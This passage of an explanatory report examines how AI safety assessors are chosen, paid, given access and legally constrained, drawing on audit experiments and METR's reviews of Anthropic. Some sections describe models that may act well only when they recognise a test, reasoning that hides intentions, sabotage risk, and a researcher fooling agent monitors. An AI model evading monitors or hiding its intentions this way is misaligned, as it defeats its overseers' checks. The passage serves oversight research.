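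1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
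4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The old system was about as bad as people in the industry had told the researchers. Auditors reported that 7 percent of unreformed plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

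The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at plants where the reforms applied. This is probably the most useful result for AI, because it means the arrangement changed what auditors reported and not just which auditors did the work. It is also some evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman and others, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

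Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The improvement came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator took its most severe actions, closure warnings and disconnection of utilities, in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up when an honest report would have put them at risk of severe penalties. The average difference also partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the unreformed group, and limiting their influence lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

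Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee, the back-checks and the bonus. The sample was too small to test each one alone. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But all the auditors at reformed plants became eligible for it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

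Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable, and back-checks do little. Without monitoring, auditors can simply keep the higher pay or pass it back to the client. Random assignment is not enough if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. These arguments are sensible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

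The researchers tentatively estimate the costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Changing the choice but not the pay

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian towns need professional accountants to audit their budgets, and until 2011 the mayor in effect chose them. A new law then replaced the mayor's choice with a computerised lottery. National rules on auditors' pay, which gave mayors little discretion, stayed the same.

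Each town switched to the lottery when its current auditor's three-year term ran out, so towns switched at different times between late 2012 and 2015. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) compared towns that had switched with towns that hadn't yet, in a sample of 5,603. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 percent to less than 1 percent. Towns increased their debt repayments by 9 percent and their net budget surpluses by 8 percent, mainly by collecting more property tax.

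These results concern budgets, not the accuracy of reports. Municipal auditors also advise towns, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. But the effects were larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. Even under the old system, towns could not normally dismiss an auditor mid-term, so the hope of reappointment seems to have done some harm by itself, as the calculation above predicts.

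The reform also had political enemies. In December 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Audits and ratings by who paid

Many clothing and consumer brands commission audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits, all by one large auditing company. Auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The analysis controlled for fixed differences between factories, so the gap does not arise simply because better factories were more likely to pay for their own audits.

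Brands nearly always decided who would pay. The choice was not random, but interviews indicated that a factory's record did not determine it. The true number of violations is unknown, so auditors may have missed many more under both arrangements.

The effect is far smaller than the one in Gujarat, possibly because the brands had ordered most of the audits, so a factory that paid had less power over the auditor than a plant in Gujarat did. If so, the power to choose an assessor matters more than who pays, which would also fit the Italian results. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

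Credit ratings are a closer match to AI in one respect, because a few agencies dominate the market. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of the conflict this creates. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. Its surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Neither study was an experiment, but both are consistent with the findings from Gujarat.

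These findings support having buyers pay for assessments. If an assessment of scan software costs $500,000, fifty hospitals could share it for $10,000 each and choose the assessor together. The vendor would still have to cooperate, but it could not replace the assessor. Miles Brundage, founder of the AI auditing institute AVERI, expects that large business customers may start to demand audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Those customers would also need to keep the vendor from picking the auditor.

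### Six arrangements for AI

The Center for Democracy and Technology has catalogued proposals that range from competing private assessors to a government body that would approve AI systems before release. The main ways of organising selection and payment are these:

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays with safeguards | The developer | The developer | The developer |
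| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers, through the fund | The fund's managers |
| Levy with assignment | A regulator, ideally by lot | Developers, through a compulsory charge | The regulator |
| Direct government testing | The government, which uses its own staff | Taxpayers | Ministers or senior officials |
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer, by switching, or the government, by withdrawing the licence |
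| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of the developer's premiums | The insurer, though the developer can change insurers |

**Developer-pays with safeguards** is close to current practice. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as deciding when and how deeply to involve assessors. The usual safeguards are a ban on fees that depend on the findings, standard contract terms, disclosure of ties, and a limit on how much of an assessor's income may come from one client. Other fields often set that limit at 10 or 15 percent. An assessor that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get nearly 17 percent from each, above either limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold.

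The main weakness is that Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers despite rotation, qualifications and the threat of decertification. A ban on contingent fees would not have removed the $5 million cost in the calculation above, which comes from future work. The best reply is that developers can start now, without a new law, and that a paid outsider is better than none. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that most of the AI audits it reviewed had no external, independent auditor. Developers could also strengthen the arrangement cheaply by giving an assessor a fixed term that the developer can neither end early nor renew. The Italian evidence suggests that removing the hope of renewal would help.

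Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Short and colleagues found that audit teams recorded 4 percent fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, which provides some support for rotation.

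The developers would still finance the fund, and they could stop contributing if they disliked its work. But no single developer could dismiss an assessor. If one of six equal contributors left, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, and the assessor that developer objected to could keep working. Contracts could also commit developers to contributing for several years.

Koivula and Tlaie take TÜV, the German system of safety inspection, as their model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The precedent is encouraging, but boiler owners had a great deal to lose from an explosion on their own premises, whereas much of the harm from a faulty AI model could fall on people with no connection to the developer.

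**A levy with assignment by a regulator** is the closest option to the Gujarat design. Developers would pay a compulsory charge, and the regulator would set a fee that covers the work, draw an assessor from a qualified list and order back-checks. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could support a much larger group of assessors.

Choosing assessors by draw needs legislation and a competent regulator, and the draw might pick someone who knows little about the system. The regulator could address this by holding a separate draw for each speciality, so that only people who understand medical imaging could be assigned the scan software. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where assessors need a long time to learn a client's business. Political pressure is harder to deal with, as the partial reversal in Italy shows. A published list and a fixed formula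 for the levy would at least make interference easier to notice.

Public institutes that test AI systems directly can use classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that private firms may never see, but they are expensive to staff. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has substantially fewer resources.

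Government inspectors can also fail. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors because the state's own inspections seemed not to be working. But a government does not have to do all the testing itself. It could keep the tests that require secret information and recheck a sample of those done by private assessors. It could also pay for outside capacity. The *Position Statement* from the European think tank interface calls for public grants and competitions to build a market of independent assessors.

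**Competing licensed verifiers.** The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this design "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to check for them, and developers must pay one of these bodies for oversight. American bills and laws call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO), and most would let the developer choose and pay it. Supporters argue that private verifiers work more closely with the technology than any agency does and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

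AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that verifiers would also compete to please developers. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors were more lax when they faced more competition. The reply is that the government can withdraw a verifier's licence and keep developers from setting the standard. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* stresses that CAISI, not the company, would define acceptable risk under the Obernolte–Trahan bill in Congress. A developer could then shop for a lenient measurement but not a lenient standard. But the law also fixed the limits in Gujarat, and the problem there was the measurements.

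The threat of losing a licence deters bad verifiers only if they are likely to be caught, so this design depends heavily on back-checks of their work. Fathom, the nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation, also has doubts about competition where the stakes are highest. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it leaves open whether there should be a single IVO and accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary schemes better than mandatory ones.

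AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on the assessment. Suppose a policy pays out $1 billion after an accident, and an assessor puts the yearly chance of one at 1 percent when it is really 3 percent. An insurer that charges $10 million a year to cover the risk would pay out an average of $30 million a year, so it has a strong reason to dismiss an assessor who understates developers' risks.

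However, insurers may not know enough to use this power well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. An insurer also cares about losses only up to the limit of the policy. If the worst accident would cost $100 billion and the policy covers $1 billion, others would bear 99 percent of the loss.

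The best reply is that compulsory insurance would give insurers the bargaining power to demand access, because a developer could not operate without a policy. That could work for frequent, moderate harms, such as a scanner missing tumours, where insurers would soon learn from claims which assessors were good. The argument is less convincing for catastrophes that have never happened.

Some of the people promoting these designs have an interest in them. Fortune lists Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, among AVERI's funders. That does not make their arguments wrong. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a payment model because evidence on the alternatives is limited, but they want the field to make progress towards one by the end of 2026. That is also the deadline for the six companies in the White House accord to hire their auditors, so the market will probably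 grow first under a model in which developers pay.

### How far the factory evidence carries over

The basic conflict probably affects AI assessors too, since it has appeared among factory auditors, town accountants and credit-rating agencies. A price too low to cover the work is also a warning sign for AI assessments, as it was in Gujarat, where an audit cost less than the measurements it was supposed to contain. A hospital that receives an assessment from a vendor can ask what it cost and estimate whether anybody could have done the work for that price.

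The remedy is harder to apply to AI, partly because there are so few developers and assessors need access to their models as well as their fees. Under random assignment, a developer could not choose its assessor, but it could still answer the assessor's questions slowly and provide poor access. Having so few developers strengthens the case for reform, since each client matters more to an assessor, but it also makes the reform easier to undermine.

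There are also few assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Italy could run a lottery because it had more than 150,000 registered accountants, and almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list after the reform. According to an abstract of another version of Vannutelli's study, the benefits increased with the auditors' expertise, which suggests a trade-off between avoiding bias and having enough knowledge. If only three organisations can test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, a lottery among them is still possible, but excluding one for a conflict of interest leaves two. One would do the assessment and the other the back-check, and they might swap places next time, so each would have a reason to go easy on the other. Gujarat avoided this by using engineering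 colleges that never competed for the same plants, and university groups or government institutes could fill that role for AI.

Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can protect quality better when there are few assessors, each with a valuable reputation to lose. But they note that recent American history suggests reputation is not reliable without oversight.

The most serious difference is probably that AI auditing lacks agreed measurements. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same procedures, and the law set a numerical limit. Brundage and colleagues report that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria. Two honest teams might therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model is safe.

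This makes it hard to punish assessors on the basis of a back-check. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reports are false, and that back-checks disagree with 90 percent of the false reports and 20 percent of the honest ones. They would flag 9 false reports and 18 honest ones, so two-thirds of the flagged reports would be honest. A bonus for matching the back-check could also lead assessors to run the same familiar tests as everybody else and stop looking for unusual faults.

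Regulators could begin by assigning assessors by lot and setting a fixed fee, since neither step needs an agreed measurement. Penalties and bonuses could then depend only on the parts of an assessment that a second team can repeat exactly. For the scan software, these might be the number of tumours it misses on a fixed set of scans, or whether the vendor's fault log matches what its engineers did. A panel could review the reasoning behind broader judgements.

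Honest reports also need to have consequences, as they did for the dirtiest plants in Gujarat. If nobody acts on an unfavorable report about an AI model, better assessors may improve public knowledge without making the model any safer.

A regulator could test much of this directly by randomising individual assessments. Each developer releases many models, so the regulator could use a lottery to decide which assessments the developer arranges and which go to an assigned assessor at a fixed fee. A separate team could then back-check a sample from both groups without knowing who had chosen the first assessor. Copying the Gujarat experiment by randomising whole developers would work less well because there are so few of them. With six developers, three under each system, there are only 20 ways to divide them. Even if all three under the new system did better than all three under the old, chance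 alone would produce that result one time in twenty.

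## Agreeing access, scope and the right to publish

An assessor chosen by lot and paid from a public fund would still have to get the system from the developer, who would want a contract first. That contract can limit what the assessor finds out even if the developer pays the assessor nothing. Suppose the hospital pays a testing firm to examine the scan software, and the vendor agrees to cooperate if the firm tests only last year's version, finishes within five days, and publishes nothing without the vendor's approval. Even an honest firm might tell the hospital almost nothing useful under those terms.

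METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement that gave it ten business days of access. Apart from METR's earlier research, most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms, but a reader who checked only for fees would have seen no cause for concern.

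### The claim and the version

A contract should begin with the claim that the assessor will test, stated precisely enough that a test could show it to be false. "The software is safe" is too vague, but an assessor could test the claim that the software misses no more than 8 percent of tumours wider than 6 millimetres on this hospital's scanners.

The parties also need to agree on the kind of work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), written from the developers' side, describes three kinds. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's tests by repeating them, reviewing their design or following the argument from results to conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the assessor applies its own methods. In supplementation, outside specialists help the developer with its internal testing, so the hospital should not count the result as an outside opinion. The Forum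 also warns that documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it runs.

A contract should specify the version of the system being assessed and its settings, just as a validation study should state them. The assessor should keep access to that version after the developer replaces it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the test. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on change, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

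### Depth of access

| Access | What it adds | Why a developer may hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves for ordinary users | Little reason once the product is on sale |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do if somebody gets round its filters | A dishonest assessor could misuse it |
| Internals | Signs of abilities or faults that the answers alone don't reveal | Rivals could learn about the design, and thieves might copy the model |
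| Documents | Training history, internal test results, known faults | They contain trade secrets |
| Staff | Answers to follow-up questions, checks on the documents | Interviews take up employees' time |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels. At AL1 the assessor can question the model and read its answers, but learns little else about it. At AL2 the assessor also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and gets substantial background information. At AL3 the assessor gets comprehensive information and full access, including the ability to retrain the model. The paper suggests that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, and that AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

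Limited access can make an assessor miss a danger. Suppose a model gives usable help with a cyberattack in 2 percent of attempts. By the formula used earlier for clean tests, an assessor who can make only 50 attempts has a 36 percent chance of seeing no successes. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to 0.2 percent. But if the assessor has to use the public version, and its filter blocks nine in ten of the harmful answers, the success rate drops to 0.2 percent and the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts rises to 55 percent. An attacker who later found a way past the filter would succeed in 2 percent of attempts.

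Limited time and information can also lead an assessor to raise false alarms. If an assessor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. An assessor with time to repeat every alarming test can cut this to about 5 percent by counting only alarms that occur twice. A model may also do alarmingly well on a biology test because the questions were in its training data, and an assessor who knows nothing about that data could mistake memorised answers for skill.

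Charnock and colleagues base their case on earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that gave assessors different levels of access. They report that evaluators often get days instead of weeks to do their testing. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Access to a developer's documents and staff can matter as much as access to its model. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned training pressure on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, making its written reasoning poor evidence of its motives. Anthropic first indicated that this pressure had been negligible.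 After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Nobody seems to have lied, but a contract that allowed only one round of written answers would probably have left the mistake uncorrected. METR also got permission to question employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published, which is a very small check on a large company.

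### What each assurance level supports

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. In simplified form, they are:

| Level | How the assessor works | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The system meets the claim, if the company's information is accurate and complete |
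| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | The company's main safety claims also fit the non-public evidence |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | The claims hold for the company as a whole, though deliberate deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods that can withstand deception | The company has not deceived the assessor about anything important |

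They recommend AAL-1, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no assessor can honestly promise that a frontier developer is hiding nothing important. The hospital faces the same limit on a smaller scale, because a two-week test of the scan software, based on the vendor's documents, would not expose a vendor that kept a second, secret log of faults.

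### Why developers hold things back

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that an assessor could use next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. An assessor who works for several developers might also pass on know-how without meaning to.

Each account a developer gives an outside evaluator is another target for thieves. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer about to give it an unreleased model would reasonably have wanted to know about the attack.

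*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), warns that publishing the details of successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards would show attackers how to do it. Publishing the test questions can also ruin the test, because later models may train on them.

Most of these problems have partial solutions. A developer can provide temporary accounts, record which files the assessor opens and show the most sensitive documents in a room on its own premises. It can also let the assessor analyse a model's internals through an interface, without handing over a copy of the model. These arrangements take staff time, but they make it harder for a developer to justify refusing access altogether.

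The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary", and assessors to show they can protect it before they receive any. It thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for assessors using their own methods. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for evaluators, want access to grow with the level of assurance. The access they list includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. They also want assessors to choose their own measures and to change the scope when something unexpected happens.

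Both sides accept the need for secrecy and the value of independent methods, but they disagree mainly about who decides what is necessary. The chain-of-thought episode supports the evaluators' position, because Anthropic did not know that its first answer needed correcting. But an assessor with an unlimited right to documents could ask for far more than it needs. A sensible compromise is to let the assessor decide what is relevant and the developer decide how to show it safely, and to have the report list every refusal.

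### Drafts, redactions and vetoes

Developers should be able to read a draft, because assessors make mistakes and may reveal a secret by accident. But comments on facts can turn into bargaining over conclusions. If the vendor has to comment in writing and the hospital can see the comments, the hospital can judge whether the vendor was correcting errors or trying to soften criticism.

When METR reviews a developer's report, it looks at how much text the developer removed, whether the stated reasons are right, whether secrecy is worth the loss to the public, and whether the missing text affects METR's disagreements with the report. A passage too sensitive for the public may still be suitable for others. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, each of which may need a different level of detail. The hospital's board could therefore read the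 full assessment under a confidentiality agreement while patients read a shorter one.

A veto over publication is much more harmful than a right to redact because it lets the developer keep warnings from the public. If no review appears, people can't tell whether the developer blocked one or never asked for one. A published approval is still as informative as it would be without the veto, as long as the veto did not influence what the assessor wrote. For example, if an assessor approves 90 percent of safe models and 30 percent of dangerous ones, an approval remains three times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

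A company's right to withdraw quietly has much the same effect. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw without announcement until they approved the use of their non-public information. METR considered this better than earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval, but acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

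### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means harmful actions the model takes on its own, such as corrupting safety research or planting weaknesses in code, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It also saw a draft critique by another Anthropic team and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It added some of its own measurements of the model.

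METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages in full would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it believed Anthropic could have released part of one. The passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. But Anthropic also told METR things in private that its report leaves out without marking a redaction, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included them. For example, Anthropic said that one experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems.

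Anthropic could redact METR's review or block it. METR could disclose any redactions and could say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. Being able to announce the review weakened the veto, because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic revised its own report after reading METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, all of which it listed.

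METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but had two major objections. The model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic also had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of the 16 believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

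METR was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence was only available after the release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

The review is good evidence that the five redactions hid nothing important to Anthropic's argument, and that skilled outsiders read the whole argument, found real weaknesses and still accepted its conclusion. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic told METR everything relevant, because METR mostly assessed material Anthropic supplied. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the review is probably closest to AAL-1.

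METR wanted future agreements to limit Anthropic to redactions rather than a veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was still subject to a veto because the agreement covering it predated Anthropic's new terms. Anthropic made no redactions to it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei proposed giving evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. As a precedent, Amodei cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

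Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun this work. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the right to demand redactions but gave up its veto over publication.

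Some tests can only be run from inside a company. According to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026), one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and would have caught the plot almost immediately with them. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

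The October access led to two publications on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

In the other publication under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on ambiguous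 material they cannot examine.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has authority that lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The comparison with banks looks weak on the last point, because a bank cannot remove its regulator's supervisors when it dislikes their findings. Anthropic would get bad publicity if it expelled METR, but that would constrain it much less than a law.

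METR's disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that closeness has not silenced it. It came only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, though, and friendships and shared assumptions usually take longer to form. One precaution would be for colleagues who never work at the company to review the embedded team's evidence and write the conclusions. Repeatable tests, which Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has called for, would also help, because another team could run them again. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks to evaluate Anthropic.)

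### Model clauses

The hospital could put the following terms into an agreement with the testing firm and the vendor before it buys the scan software. The time periods are suggestions, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording.

1. Claim. The assessor will test whether the software misses no more than 8 percent of tumours wider than 6 millimetres on the hospital's scanners. The assessor may add questions if it finds signs of another problem.

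2. Version. The vendor will supply the version and settings that the hospital will use, and keep that version available for a year so that others can repeat the tests. The vendor will tell the hospital and the assessor about every later change that could affect the results.

3. Access. The vendor will provide the software, its internal test results, its fault log and a description of its training data. The assessor may interview relevant employees without their managers present.

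4. Refusals. The assessor decides what further information is relevant. The vendor may choose a secure way to show it. The report will list anything that the vendor refuses to provide.

5. Time. The assessor will have 20 working days, starting when all the agreed access works. If the access fails, the vendor will add the lost days.

6. Security. The assessor will use named accounts, protect patients' data and the vendor's secrets, and report any breach within 24 hours.

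7. Drafts. The vendor will have ten working days to identify factual errors and confidential information, in writing. The assessor decides what to correct, and the hospital may read the vendor's comments.

8. Redactions. The vendor may remove only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The public report will mark each redaction, give the reason and state whether the missing text affects the conclusions. The hospital will receive the full report in confidence. A lawyer acceptable to both sides will settle any dispute about a redaction within ten working days.

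9. Publication. The assessor may publish its report 30 days after sending the draft, without the vendor's approval. It may disclose at any time that the assessment is under way.

10. Termination. The vendor may end the assessment early only for a serious breach of the security terms, and must give its reasons in writing. The assessor may then publish those reasons and its findings so far, subject to the same rules on redaction. The vendor will not punish the assessor for an unfavourable report by cutting off its access to other products.

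## Applying the legal rules on auditor independence

Unlike the hospital's ten clauses, which bind the vendor only if it signs them, a statute applies without the developer's agreement, and legislators have begun to write rules on who may audit an AI company. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. California has passed two laws about the assessors, and six companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as professionals "who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them", and most of the new rules do not change that relationship.

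### The rules side by side

Illinois's SB 315 makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Illinois House passed it 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

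California's two bills became law on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) contain the final texts.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
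|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an assessment | Large frontier developers, every year | Nobody | Nobody | The six signatories, by promise |
| Who may assess | An independent third-party auditor | An IVO that the state designates | A registered AI auditor | An independent external auditor or evaluator |
| Barred ties and job moves | Any financial interest beyond the fee | Operational or management dependence on the assessed party | Interests likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, job talks during the audit, some recent employees | None listed |
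| Payment | A fee, but not a contingent one | A market-rate fee from the assessed party, but not a contingent one | Reasonable pay, with no express ban on contingent fees | Not specified |
| Publication | Requirements for publishing audit results | The IVO reports yearly on its methods and funding | The report goes to the audited company | Reports go to a committee of the board |
| Sanctions | Civil penalties | Loss of designation | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general | None |
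| Start | Law in 2027, audits in 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | January 2029 | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

Some older rules from Europe and from accounting make useful comparisons. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, limits what auditors of listed companies may do for their clients, and the Securities and Exchange Commission sets the detailed rules.

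| | EU code of practice | DSA Article 37 | Sarbanes-Oxley and SEC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an assessment | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with exceptions | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, every year | Companies listed in the US, every year |
| Who may assess | Qualified independent external evaluators | Independent organisations with proven expertise | Accounting firms registered with the federal audit regulator |
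| Barred ties and job moves | Financial, operational or management dependence | Related consulting within 12 months before or after the audit, more than ten years in a row as auditor | A list of consulting services, some moves into senior finance jobs, more than five years in a row as lead partner |
| Payment | No separate rule on fees | The platform pays, but not a contingent fee | The company pays a fee that is not contingent, and its audit committee chooses the auditor |
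| Publication | Available reports go to the EU's AI Office | The platform publishes the report within three months | The auditor's report appears with the company's accounts |
| Sanctions | Fines under the AI Act | Fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Fines, loss of registration |
| Start | 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 2023 | 2002 |

### Who needs an audit, and who may do it

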